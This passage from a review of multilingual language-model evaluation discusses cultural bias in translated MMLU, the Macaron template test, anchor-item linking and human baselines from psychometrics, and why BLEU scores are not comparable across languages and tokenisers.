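Asking about American history in every language keeps the content equal, but it may still favour English. Zhang and colleagues found that models do relatively better on questions about a local culture when asked in the local language. If the same is true of American culture, a translated MMLU shows a larger lead for English than neutral questions would.

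Using only the culturally agnostic questions avoids this problem but changes the mix of subjects on the test. About 68% of the humanities questions are culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Removing the sensitive questions increases the share of science and mathematics from 33% of the test to 45% and reduces that of the humanities from 23% to 10%. A model that is good at maths and weak in history will benefit from this change, regardless of its cultural knowledge.

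This complicates Singh and colleagues' best-known result, that cultural content changes the ranking of models. They ranked 14 models on each type of question and compared those rankings with the ranking on the whole annotated sample. The culturally agnostic questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language and the culturally sensitive ones 5.7. But the agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking they produce is bound to be closer to the overall one. Scores on the sensitive questions are also noisier because there are fewer of them, and more than half are humanities questions.

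Thellmann and colleagues ran a fairer version of this comparison, with equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions. They measured how well the two model rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94 in all six languages, so about 96% of the pairs kept their order. But their 29 models ranged from fewer than half a billion parameters to 123 billion, and almost any test will rank a tiny model below a huge one. Singh and colleagues chose models known for strong multilingual performance, which are presumably closer in ability and so change places more easily. Cultural content seems to affect rankings mainly when the models are similar in ability.

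### Can a translated test stand in for a local one?

One way to judge a test is to check whether the models that score well on it are the ones users prefer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared benchmark scores with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. For Chinese, scores on CMMLU, a local counterpart to MMLU, correlated at 0.68 with users' judgments, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English benchmarks is not enough.

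Their other results make the role of translation less clear. MGSM, which is also translated from English, and the science test ARC reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.85 across languages, as good as the local Chinese test or better. XQuAD, a translated reading test, reached only 0.11 to 0.30. A test's subject and type of task may therefore matter more than whether it was translated. Users' votes also measure more than knowledge, since 30% to 45% of the users' requests were for help with writing.

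Thellmann and colleagues also point out that strong models do well on most tests and please users, so two measures can agree mainly because both reflect general strength. Their comparison of MMLU, machine-translated by DeepL, with Nordic and Baltic tests is designed to account for this. It covers seven pairings in five languages.

Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, ranges from 0.89 for the Swedish entrance and licensing exams to 0.51 for SwedishFacts. About 94% of model pairs are in the same order on both tests in the first case and about 76% in the second. In three of the pairings, the same five models lead both tests. The top of the ranking is less reliable than this suggests, because the two top-three lists share only one model for the Swedish exams and two for the Estonian ones. Someone who used translated MMLU to find the best model for Swedish exam questions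 could easily pick the wrong one.

They then fitted two regressions for each pairing. The first predicts a model's local score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test with the same content in every language. The second adds the translated MMLU score:

local score = β₀ + β₁ · log(size) + β₂ · Belebele + β₃ · translated MMLU

If the second regression fits clearly better, translated MMLU contains information about the local test that size and reading ability do not provide. R² is the share of the variation between models that a regression explains, so the increase in R² measures the improvement. The table also gives this increase as a share of the variation that the first regression left unexplained, calculated from the published partial correlations.

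| Local test | Culturally sensitive questions | Rank agreement | R² without translated MMLU | Increase in R² | Share of remaining variation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
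| Estonian school exams | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
| Estonian questions from a multilingual exam collection | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | None |

Thellmann and colleagues call a result robust if it is statistically significant, remains different from zero when they resample the models, and stays significant when they remove any one family of models. A marginal result is significant but fails one of the other checks. The Danish result, for example, loses its significance when they remove any one of the Llama, Qwen, or Cohere families.

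A translated test can be a good predictor and still increase R² only slightly. Model size and Belebele already explain 95% of the variation on the Danish citizenship tests, so translated MMLU could add very little. Belebele is also a parallel test with no special Danish content, so ranking these 29 models hardly requires questions about Denmark.

The share of culturally sensitive questions in a local test doesn't reliably indicate how well translated MMLU predicts scores on it either. That share is six times as large in the Norwegian quiz as in the Swedish exams, but translated MMLU predicts the Norwegian scores nearly as well. The smaller set of Estonian questions is mostly culturally agnostic but has the second-lowest agreement with translated MMLU, perhaps because it has only 224 questions and its scores are noisy. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that translated MMLU works best where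 its subjects overlap with those of the local test, as they do for medicine, science and school history.

SwedishFacts is the one clear failure. Adding translated MMLU brings no significant improvement (p = 0.242), and this holds whichever model family is removed. The natural explanation is that a test made in America does not measure knowledge of Swedish people and events. The lack of answer options in SwedishFacts may matter too, since a model may pick the right name from four options but fail to produce it without them. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it would miss this difference even if it were full of questions about Sweden.

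The other tests suggest that local content is not the whole explanation. Nearly all of the Danish citizenship questions are about Denmark, yet when they are given with answer options, the ranking still agrees with translated MMLU at 0.82. However, that test covers civic knowledge that applicants can study for, while SwedishFacts may cover more obscure facts. Adding answer options to SwedishFacts, or removing them from the Swedish exams, would help to show how much local content matters. The null result is also tentative. When Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for each model's English MMLU score, the estimated effect of translated MMLU became weakly positive, although it was still not significant in the main test (p = 0.092).

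All of these results are about ranking models within one language. They do not show that a model that scores 70% on translated MMLU in Swedish and 60% in Estonian would have a similar gap on local exams. In *MultiLoKo*, replacing translated questions with local ones left the average ranking of models unchanged but reordered the languages. The evidence also comes from five northern European languages with good machine translation, so it may not apply to a language like Lingala.

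### Comparability or local relevance

Translated questions have a clear advantage for comparing a model's ability in two languages because they start out equally difficult. But the comparison covers only the content shared by both versions. The translated part of *Global PIQA* can show a developer that a model reasons about everyday objects almost as well in Lingala as in French, but not whether it can help someone in Kinshasa with a local recipe.

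Translated questions leave out some of what it takes to know a language. Choenni and colleagues cite a study in which a model understood the saying "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but failed on its Indonesian counterpart, which says that bamboo shoots are not far from the clump. An English test translated into Indonesian would include the saying about the apple but not the one about bamboo, so a model could match its English score and still misunderstand things that Indonesians commonly say.

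Whether to use translated or separately written tests depends on what the results will be used for. A company that wants to know whether its model loses ability outside English should use carefully checked translations, preferably of culturally agnostic questions. A school in Estonia choosing a model should use Estonian exam questions, and it doesn't matter whether Swedish exams are easier. Someone comparing how well a model understands local life in different countries needs local content and equal difficulty, and neither kind of test provides both.

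## Matching difficulty across cultures with templates, shared questions and human baselines

Test-makers can keep local content and still partly control difficulty. They can write every culture's questions from the same templates, include a few shared questions that link the separate tests, or compare each model's score with that of native speakers.

### The same templates in twenty countries

In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 templates, which are multiple-choice questions with blanks. One template asks how many of a small traditional unit make up a larger one. An Egyptian writer might fill in the kirat and the feddan, and a Japanese writer the shaku and the ken. Each template has labels for the reasoning it requires (seven types, such as mathematical, causal and spatial) and the part of culture it covers (22 categories, such as food, naming and funerals).

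For each of 20 countries, two native speakers filled in the templates in English with facts that most local people would recognise, skipping templates that made no sense there. They took the wrong options from the same culture so that a model could not find the answer by ruling out foreign ones. Whoever wrote a question then translated it into the local language. Three other native speakers answered every translated question, and the researchers corrected the answer key where these answers revealed a mistake. The researchers also turned each question into one true and one false statement in both languages, for a total of 11,862 items.

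Templates remove one important cause of unequal difficulty. Averaged over 21 models, accuracy ranges from 93% on a template about guessing a friend's birthplace from a surname to 36% on one about how many provinces are smaller than a given province. If writers chose their own question types, a country whose writers liked counting questions would have a much harder test. In *Macaron*, all 20 countries have nearly the same mix of templates.

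The difficulty still depends on what the writers put in the blanks. A Japanese surname nearly always points to Japan, while many Egyptian surnames are also common in Sudan or Syria, so the surname question may be harder in its Egyptian version. Writers may also disagree about what most locals know.

### Asking the local questions in English too

Each question exists in English and in the local language, so researchers can change the language while keeping the content the same. The table shows the multiple-choice results. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.

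| Group | Models | English | Local language | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, reasoning | 3 | 82.4% | 81.1% | −1.3 | −4.2 to +0.8 |
| Closed, other | 6 | 78.1% | 75.8% | −2.3 | −6.7 to +0.2 |
| Open-weight | 12 | 60.4% | 53.6% | −6.8 | −13.9 to −0.6 |

The table is weak evidence that reasoning or being closed makes a model better at local languages. All three closed reasoning models are versions of Google's Gemini, and one of them accounts for nearly the whole gap. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap of DeepSeek's open model from 5.6 points to 0.6 but increased that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 4.2. Size matters too, since the seven open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lose 8.8 points on average and the larger ones lose 4.0.

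On the true-or-false statements, the open-weight models score only 2.4 points lower in the local languages than in English. But they score just 60% in English, 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so they lose about 24% of their margin above chance, compared with 19% on the multiple-choice questions. The small drop in points therefore doesn't mean they handle the local languages better on the true-or-false statements.

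As with other translated questions, subtracting the log-odds in English from those in Arabic cancels out both the difficulty of the Egyptian questions and the model's knowledge of Egypt. One can therefore compare Egypt's gap with Japan's, at least in log-odds, even if one country's questions are harder. Elsetohy and colleagues found the largest gaps for Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. Chinese was nearly the only language in which models did slightly better than in English, perhaps because several of the models were Chinese.

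The cancellation isn't perfect. Zhang and colleagues found that models recall local facts more easily in the local language, so a model can show a small gap even if its command of that language is weaker. The question writers also worked in English first, and a language model corrected the grammar of only the English versions. Each country has only about 99 questions. If a model answers a fifth of them correctly in one language but not the other, the 95% margin of error on that country's gap is about nine percentage points.

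On the local-language items, the 21 models average 61% in Egyptian Arabic and 73% in Japanese. The language, the models' knowledge of the country and the difficulty of the questions all differ between these two scores, and comparing the scores directly doesn't cancel out any of these differences. But the results for different kinds of model suggest that the Egyptian questions are not much harder. Four reasoning models score almost the same in Egyptian Arabic (80.5%) and Japanese (81.8%), while the ten open-weight models in the same breakdown score 46.6% and 63.9%. If the Egyptian questions were much harder, the strongest models would presumably do worse on them too.

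### Linking separate tests

School testing has faced this problem for decades. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, puts many of the same questions into every country's version. These questions, called anchor items, make it possible to place different tests on one scale.

The invented example below again uses separately written Thai and Swedish tests, each taken by speakers of that language, but both tests now also include translations of the same four questions. Analysts fit the simplest item response model to each group's answers separately, setting the average difficulty of the local questions to zero each time. In this model, the log-odds of a correct answer are ability minus difficulty (θ − b).

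| Shared question | Difficulty on the Thai scale | Difficulty on the Swedish scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| C | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

Questions A, B and C are each 1.2 units higher on the Swedish scale. If translation did not change their difficulty, the difference must come from the scales' zero points, so the average local Thai question is 1.2 units harder than the average local Swedish one. This holds even if the Swedish speakers are better educated, because they would then do better on the shared and local questions alike.

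Suppose a model answers 60% of the local Thai questions and 75% of the local Swedish ones correctly. If the local questions within each test are equally hard and nobody guesses, its ability is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 on the Thai scale and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 on the Swedish scale. Adding 1.2 to the Thai figure converts it to 1.61 on the Swedish scale, so the model is better at the Thai material despite scoring 15 points lower. With an ability of 1.61, it would have scored 83% on the local Swedish questions.

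Judging by the other three questions, question D should have a difficulty of 0.3 on the Thai scale, but its difficulty is 1.9. Perhaps the Thai translator used a rare word. When a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, psychometricians call it differential item functioning (DIF). Keeping question D would lower the average difference from 1.2 to 0.8 and shrink the model's advantage in Thai from 0.5 units to 0.1, so the analysts would normally leave it out of the link.

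A test has measurement invariance if its questions relate to ability in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, calls this necessary for comparing populations. One weaker form, metric invariance, gives the groups a common unit but not necessarily a common zero point, as with Celsius and Kelvin.

Shared questions can also correct for differences in the unit of measurement between two tests. In *Cross-Language Test Equating*, Woodcock and Muñoz-Sandoval (1994) linked English and Spanish tests of vocabulary, analogies, reading and writing. They translated some of the English questions, put them into the Spanish tests and plotted each question's difficulty in English against its difficulty in Spanish. After considering which outliers to drop, they used both the mean and the spread of the difficulties to convert Spanish results to the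 English scale.

According to the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages*, PISA has a less drastic remedy than dropping a question: it gives the question a separate difficulty value in any country where the common value doesn't fit. The question still helps measure that country's pupils but no longer helps link their scores to those of other countries. In the 2022 mathematics test, more than 85% of the questions kept the common difficulty in 115 of 125 groups, each defined by country and language. In reading, however, 34 of Vietnam's 87 questions needed their own difficulty, and the OECD could not establish a strong link between Vietnam's results and the international scale.

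### When translation changes the shared questions

Vietnam's case is extreme, but smaller shifts are common. Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999), in *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, examined an Israeli university entrance test translated from Hebrew into Russian. About 34% of the questions worked differently in the two languages. Among the analogy questions, 65% did, and most of these favoured the Russian speakers. The main causes were changes in word difficulty, format, content and cultural relevance.

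*Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA* (Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur) measured how far each question's difficulty in a country departs from its international value. In the PISA reading test of 2000, the average departure was 0.33 units, enough to turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 58%. The average was 0.32 for Indo-European languages and 0.43 for others. Between Australian states, which all used the same English text, it was only about 0.15, and small samples probably caused most of that.

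Translation seems to account for some of the difference. In PISA, countries that shared one Dutch, French, German or Italian translation differed by about 0.15 units, while Spanish-speaking countries, which each made their own, differed by about 0.30. But in PIRLS, a reading test for younger children, the pattern was nearly reversed. Countries with independent French or Spanish translations differed by 0.20 or less, and those that adapted a common Russian version differed by about 0.29. Culture, schooling and the quality of individual translations probably matter as well.

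Dhar and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages.

| Test | Questions with a significant shift | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
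|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | 48% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 units |
| Global MMLU | 32% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 units |

These shifts are several times as large as those among PISA pupils, although the estimates are noisier because there are fewer models than pupils. Swahili has the highest rate on both tests, tied with Telugu in maths. Avoiding cultural content doesn't solve the problem, since 45% of the science, technology and maths questions in Global MMLU shifted, compared with 24% in the humanities. However, science questions kept a more consistent order of difficulty across languages. Neither result is very precise, because there were fewer than 70 questions per subject on average.

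Random shifts tend to cancel out when there are enough anchors. If the shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, 30 anchors with PISA's amount of variation would link two languages to within about 5 points for a model that scores around 50%. With the shifts that Dhar and colleagues found in MGSM, the margin would be about 12 points. Using the most stable questions as anchors would reduce the margin, but choosing them requires results from many models in every language.

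Adding more shared questions doesn't help if translation makes all of them harder. If every shared question becomes one unit harder in Telugu, none of them stands out, and every model appears one unit weaker in Telugu. Choosing the questions with the most stable rankings doesn't reveal the problem, because a shift that affects all questions equally leaves their order unchanged.

One precaution is to translate in both directions, so that neither language always has the originals. Angoff and Modu (1973), in *Equating the Scales of the Spanish-Language Prueba de Aptitud Academica*, did this to link a Spanish-language college admissions test to the SAT. They translated a set of questions from each test into the other language and kept the questions that worked well for both groups of test takers. When Angoff and Cook (1988) repeated the exercise in *Equating the Scores of the Prueba de Aptitud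 Academica*, they found the Spanish-language test easier in both its verbal and mathematical parts. Their conversion table for mathematics agreed well with the earlier one, but the verbal table agreed less closely. They suggested that better methods or a gradual change in the tests might explain the difference. The weaker verbal agreement also fits the general pattern that verbal questions are harder to translate without changing their difficulty.

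### Who should answer the linking questions

Another method links tests through people who speak both languages. Cascallar and Dorans (2003) used it in *Linking Scores from Tests of Similar Content Given in Different Languages* to link the same two admissions tests, identifying bilingual test-takers with a test of language proficiency. The method works only if the test-takers are equally able in both languages. The same language model can take a test in every language, but we can't assume it is equally able in each, because that is what we are trying to find out.

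Anchor items create a subtler problem when the analysis uses only models' answers. If all models knew little about Thailand, they would do well on the shared questions and badly on the local Thai ones, and the analysis would treat the local questions as very hard. Correcting for that difficulty would then raise the models' scores and hide the lack of knowledge that a localised test is supposed to detect. The translated questions in *Global PIQA* could serve as anchors for its local ones, but the link would have this flaw if it relied only on models' answers.

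The average difference between Thai and Swedish would then depend entirely on the shared questions. The local questions would only show which models are better or worse than average in each language. This is why native speakers set the difficulties in the worked example. They know their own country, so if they find a local question hard, unfamiliarity with the country is probably not the reason.

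### Comparing models with native speakers

If native speakers take the local tests anyway, there is a way to do without shared questions. One can subtract the speakers' log-odds on a test from the model's, and the difficulty of the test cancels out:

(θ_model − b) − (θ_speakers − b) = θ_model − θ_speakers

Suppose a model scores 70% on both a Thai test and a Swedish test, while native speakers score 95% on the Thai test and 80% on the Swedish one. Assuming no one gets answers right by guessing, the model is 2.1 log-odds units below the Thai speakers but only 0.5 below the Swedish speakers.

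In TyDi QA, Multilingual BERT scores nearly the same in English and Russian, but that is 90% of the human score in English and only 72% in Russian. Disagreements between annotators also affect the human scores.

The correction assumes that the native speakers in each language are equally able. If less educated Thai speakers had taken the test and scored 80%, the model would have been 0.5 units below the speakers in both languages. Recruiting comparable people is difficult. Both of *Macaron*'s Chinese question writers have doctorates, while one of its South African writers has a diploma and the other has at most a high-school education. Recruiting only university graduates would not make the groups equal, because graduates are a more select group where few people go to university. PISA avoids part of this problem by testing pupils of the same age, but a benchmark for adults has no such obvious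 reference group.

*Macaron* reports how often all three of the native speakers who checked the questions chose the same answer, though it doesn't publish human scores. They agreed on 91.3% of the Egyptian questions and 91.8% of the Japanese ones. If their mistakes were independent, each person was right about 97% of the time in both countries. This is some evidence that the Egyptian questions are not much harder for local people, and that the models' 12-point disadvantage in Egyptian Arabic is mostly a real weakness.

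But scores this high are a poor measure of difficulty. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, a test of facts that schoolchildren know gets about the same score as a somewhat harder one. Some of the checkers may also have looked up answers, since few people can say from memory how many provinces are smaller than a given one, and that would make the scores an even worse measure.

Log-odds are also very sensitive near the top of the scale. An improvement from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.7, as much as an improvement from 50% to 67%, even though it is only one more correct answer on a test of 100 questions. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. Dividing the model's score by the human score avoids both problems, but when people score close to 100% in every language, the division hardly changes the scores. A useful human baseline therefore requires questions that some native speakers get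 wrong because they do not know the answer.

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compares people with GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on a language comprehension test, and estimates how the difference between people and models varies by language. Like item response theory, its statistical model allows each question its own difficulty and each participant their own ability. It treats every run of a language model as a separate participant, but repeated runs of one model are much more alike than different people are. More runs therefore give a more precise result for that model but little information about other models.

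The subtraction also works only if people and models find the same questions hard, and often they don't. For example, models average only 36% on *Macaron*'s question about the size of provinces, while the native speakers who checked the test agreed on about 91% of all questions. If one country's test had more counting questions than another's, models would fall further behind that country's native speakers even if they knew both countries equally well. Templates reduce this problem because every country gets roughly the same number of counting questions. A human baseline would help show whether the writers in one country had filled the blanks with more obscure facts.

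## BLEU and how languages divide text into words

A parallel test set can give a translation system the same content in every language, but the scoring rule may still affect languages differently. BLEU counts matching words and short phrases, and languages differ in what counts as one word and how much meaning a word carries.

### How to calculate BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It combines the precisions p₁ to p₄ of n-grams from one to four tokens long, and an n-gram can match at most as often as it occurs in the reference:

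BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get a perfect score by writing only the few words it was sure of. If the output has c tokens and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r. An output 10% shorter than the reference loses about 10% of its score.

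BLEU is calculated once for the whole test set, from the total matches, n-grams and lengths, rather than averaged over sentences. The documentation of SacreBLEU, a standard program for computing BLEU, describes an English–German system with precisions of 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%. Their geometric mean is 20.8%, and the output is slightly longer than the reference, so there is no penalty for brevity and BLEU is 20.8 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. More than half of this system's words match the reference, so a score of about 20 does not mean that a fifth of the words are right.

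### The same mistake in English and Turkish

Turkish is an agglutinative language, meaning that it builds long words from many meaningful parts. The sentence "Evlerinizden geldim" means "I came from your houses". Its first word consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-iniz* (your) and *-den* (from). Suppose a system translates this sentence into both languages and makes the same mistake in each, using the singular "house" instead of the plural "houses". The calculation below stops at word pairs because the Turkish sentence has only two words.

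| Output | Reference | Matching words | Matching pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I came from your house | I came from your houses | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | √(4/5 × 3/4) = 0.77 |
| Evinizden geldim | Evlerinizden geldim | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | √(1/2 × 0) = 0 |

The same mistake affects a fifth of the words in the English sentence and half of those in the Turkish one. It also means that the only word pair in the Turkish sentence doesn't match, so the Turkish score is zero, because a geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero. Some programs use smoothing, which replaces zero counts with a positive value and would lift the Turkish score above zero.

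Most of the difference disappears if the tokeniser cuts the words of the same two translations into morphemes, their meaningful parts. The Turkish output then has six tokens (*ev, iniz, den, gel, di, m*), all of which match, and four of its five pairs match. The reference has a seventh token, *ler*, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/6) = 0.85 and the score is 0.76. The English output scores 0.82 when the tokeniser cuts "houses" into "house" and "s".

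Counting matches over a whole test set reduces the effect of word length but does not remove it. In a test of ten sentences of this length, with one such mistake and nine perfect translations, English scores 0.98 and Turkish 0.92. With such a mistake in five of the ten sentences, English scores 0.89 and Turkish 0.61.

Real sentences are longer, and their word counts usually differ by less than five to two. *A Hybrid Morpheme-Word Representation for Machine Translation of Morphologically Rich Languages* (Luong, Nakov and Kan, 2019) uses 2,000 parallel sentences that average 29.0 words in English and 20.7 in Finnish, another agglutinative language. The average numbers of morphemes are almost equal, at 33.1 in English and 34.5 in Finnish.

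Suppose, for a rough estimate, that a share q of the words is right and the errors fall at random. About qⁿ of the n-grams then match, and the geometric mean for n from 1 to 4 is q^2.5. With six wrong words in an average sentence, BLEU is about 56 in English and 43 in Finnish. Correcting one of the six adds 6.3 points in English and 7.6 in Finnish, so gains aren't comparable either. In practice two mistakes will sometimes fall in the same long Finnish word, which would narrow the gap.

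### Evidence from Finnish and the Turkic languages

Luong and colleagues' best system scored 14.8 on its Finnish output when BLEU counted words and 55.6 when it counted morphemes. They also found 16,262 phrases in the output that were spelled much like the corresponding phrase in the reference, but only 6,758 were identical. Most of the others had the right words with different endings, which get no credit when BLEU counts whole words.

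BLEU computed on morphemes can disagree with human judgments. Luong and colleagues compared a system that translated word by word with one that worked in morphemes. The morpheme system scored higher on morpheme BLEU (55.3 to 53.1), but four Finnish speakers who judged 50 sentences preferred the word system in 95 comparisons and the morpheme system in 70. Ordinary BLEU also ranked the word system higher. Smaller tokens may make the counts more equal between languages but make the score a worse guide to quality within one language, since a word with three correct parts and a wrong ending may be badly wrong.

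Human ratings suggest that BLEU exaggerates the difference between translating into Turkish and its relatives and translating out of them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages*, Mirzakhalov, Babu and colleagues (2021) trained systems in both directions on the same sentence pairs. BLEU scores for translation into a Turkic language were typically about half those for translation out of it. On a news test, for example, the score was 6.6 from English into Uzbek and 12.3 from Uzbek into English.

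Bilingual speakers then rated samples of up to 250 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, once for how much of the meaning the translation kept and once for how natural the text was. Where possible, the same people rated both directions. The ratings were much closer together than the BLEU scores, and Mirzakhalov and colleagues call the BLEU gaps exaggerated and even misleading.

The ratings don't show that the two directions are equally good, because a five-point scale can miss real differences. A system translating into Uzbek also has to choose word endings that the English often doesn't determine. Some of the BLEU gap is therefore probably real, but BLEU alone can't show how much.

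### Which BLEU scores can be compared

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, argue that BLEU scores can be compared only when the target language and the tokenisation are both fixed. "I will have been programming" is five words in English but could be a single word in a language with enough endings, so the English version has more chances of a partial match. Splitting text into finer tokens also produces more partial credit. A score of 40 into English and 20 into Turkish therefore cannot show that the Turkish translations are worse.

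Their own experiment illustrates what remains valid. They took sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings that were available in all 21 languages they studied, trained 40 systems on the same content, and tested each on the same 2,000 sentences.

| Language | BLEU into English | BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| Greek | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| Estonian | 39.3 | 27.7 |
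| Finnish | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| Lithuanian | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.5 | 38.7 |

Readers can compare the scores for translation into English, because every system had to produce the same English sentences and the program split them into words in the same way. Of the 20 languages, Lithuanian was the hardest to translate into English and Spanish the easiest. The scores for translation from English each involve a different target language, so Estonian's 27.7 doesn't show that the Estonian translations are worse than the Lithuanian ones. Readers can't compare the two columns with each other either. Bugliarello and colleagues conclude that translating into English is harder than translating from it, although the averages seem to show the opposite. They use cross-mutual information, a measure based on the probabilities that the systems assign to the reference texts.

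Even the comparison of source languages is imperfect, because many of the sentences are themselves translations. A Lithuanian sentence translated from English may be easier to translate back into English than one originally written in Lithuanian, and Bugliarello and colleagues could not fully control for this.

BLEU scores for the same target language are also not directly comparable if the test texts differ. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, mentions well-known tests of translation from Arabic and Chinese into English on which systems scored in the high 40s and later the low 50s. These tests had four reference translations for each sentence, and an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. Over time, people came to associate certain language pairs with high scores without knowing about the extra references.

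BLEU is best suited to comparing two systems on the same test in the same target language, but it works better in some languages than in others. Across Mirzakhalov and colleagues' systems, BLEU's correlation with ratings of how well translations preserved meaning was 0.75 for translation into non-Turkic languages and 0.62 for translation into Turkic ones. They had ratings for only 14 systems, so the difference could be due to chance.

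A larger test in *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on evaluating sign language translation, points the same way. It used pairs of sentences that share most of their words, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings. BLEU scored a pair with the same meaning above a pair with different meanings about 71% of the time in English, 55% in Japanese and 53% in Korean, where guessing would give 50%. *Beyond BLEU* links the low figures to the tokeniser, which split Japanese and Korean into single characters. These pairs are deliberately hard for any score based on shared words, so BLEU should do better on ordinary translations, but a slightly higher BLEU score probably means less in Korean than in English.

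### Different settings, different scores

BLEU scores also depend on the settings of the program that calculates them. Post scored the output of one online translation system several times, changing only how he prepared the output and the reference. His settings included a tokeniser that researchers often ran themselves, the same tokeniser with compounds such as "rich-text" split in two, and the tokeniser built into the official scoring program of WMT, the main annual machine translation conference.

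| Setting | German to English | English to German | English to Russian | English to Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' tokeniser | 31.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| With compounds split | 31.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| WMT's tokeniser | 33.0 | 26.6 | 32.0 | 19.9 |

The largest difference is 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements papers report. The direction of the change also varies by language. Replacing the researchers' tokeniser with WMT's raises the German score and lowers the Russian one, so the gap between them shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.4.

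Some mistakes in computing BLEU affect one language's scores far more than another's. Older translation systems often replaced rare words with a placeholder, and Post tested the mistake of doing the same to the reference translation, which makes two different rare words count as a match. The score for translation into Czech rose by 0.2 points, but the score for translation into Finnish rose by 3.2, presumably because Finnish has many word forms that occur only once or twice in the training data.

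Post wrote SacreBLEU to end this variation. Researchers give the program ordinary text, and it applies its own tokeniser and can download the references for standard tests. It also prints its settings, such as the number of references, treatment of capital letters, tokeniser, smoothing method and program version. Anyone with the same translations can then reproduce the score exactly.

Reproducible scores are still not comparable across languages. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser relies on spaces and punctuation, but Japanese has no spaces between words. In an example from the documentation, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. If the user names the target language, SacreBLEU switches to special tokenisers for Japanese, Chinese and Korean. This produces more sensible scores, but a Japanese score and a German score then come from different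 tokenisers.

### One tokeniser for every language

Special tokenisers exist for only a minority of languages. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test set for scoring translations in 101 languages. Professionals translated its 3,001 English sentences, taken from Wikipedia's sister projects for news, children's books and travel, into all the other languages. Burmese and Khmer do not mark words with spaces, and many of the languages had no tokeniser that researchers agreed on.

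One solution, spBLEU, uses a single tokeniser for all the languages. The tokeniser, SentencePiece, was trained on text in all of them to produce a list of 256,000 pieces, each a character or a sequence of characters that often occur together. Common words tend to become one piece and rare words several. SentencePiece treats a space like any other character, so it can cut up Khmer in the same way as French. spBLEU cuts the output and the reference into these pieces, then applies the ordinary BLEU formula.

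The text available for training the tokeniser ranges from 377 million sentences in Finnish to 336,000 in Lingala. If the tokeniser were trained on text in those proportions, almost none of its pieces would suit Lingala. Goyal and colleagues therefore sampled languages with little text more often than their share of the total. A common way to do this is to raise each language's share to a power below 1. A power of 0.3, for example, reduces the ratio between Finnish and Lingala from about 1,100 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

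In French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, spBLEU had a rank correlation of 0.99 with BLEU computed with each language's usual tokeniser. In Tamil, which is agglutinative, the correlation was only 0.41. The two scores measure different things in Tamil, but we cannot say which is better without human ratings for the language.

Goyal and colleagues compared spBLEU rankings with human rankings of systems translating from English into Pashto, Russian and Chinese. The two rankings of the five Pashto systems were identical. For Chinese, they differed on only one of the 21 pairs of systems, but that difference changed which system ranked first. For Russian, spBLEU agreed somewhat less with the human ranking than ordinary BLEU did (a Kendall's tau of 0.71 compared with 0.80).

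Each of these checks concerns systems translating into a single language. They support using spBLEU to choose between Pashto systems, but they do not test whether a score of 20 in Pashto means the same as a score of 20 in Russian. A shared tokeniser meets only one of Bugliarello and colleagues' two conditions, because the target language still changes.

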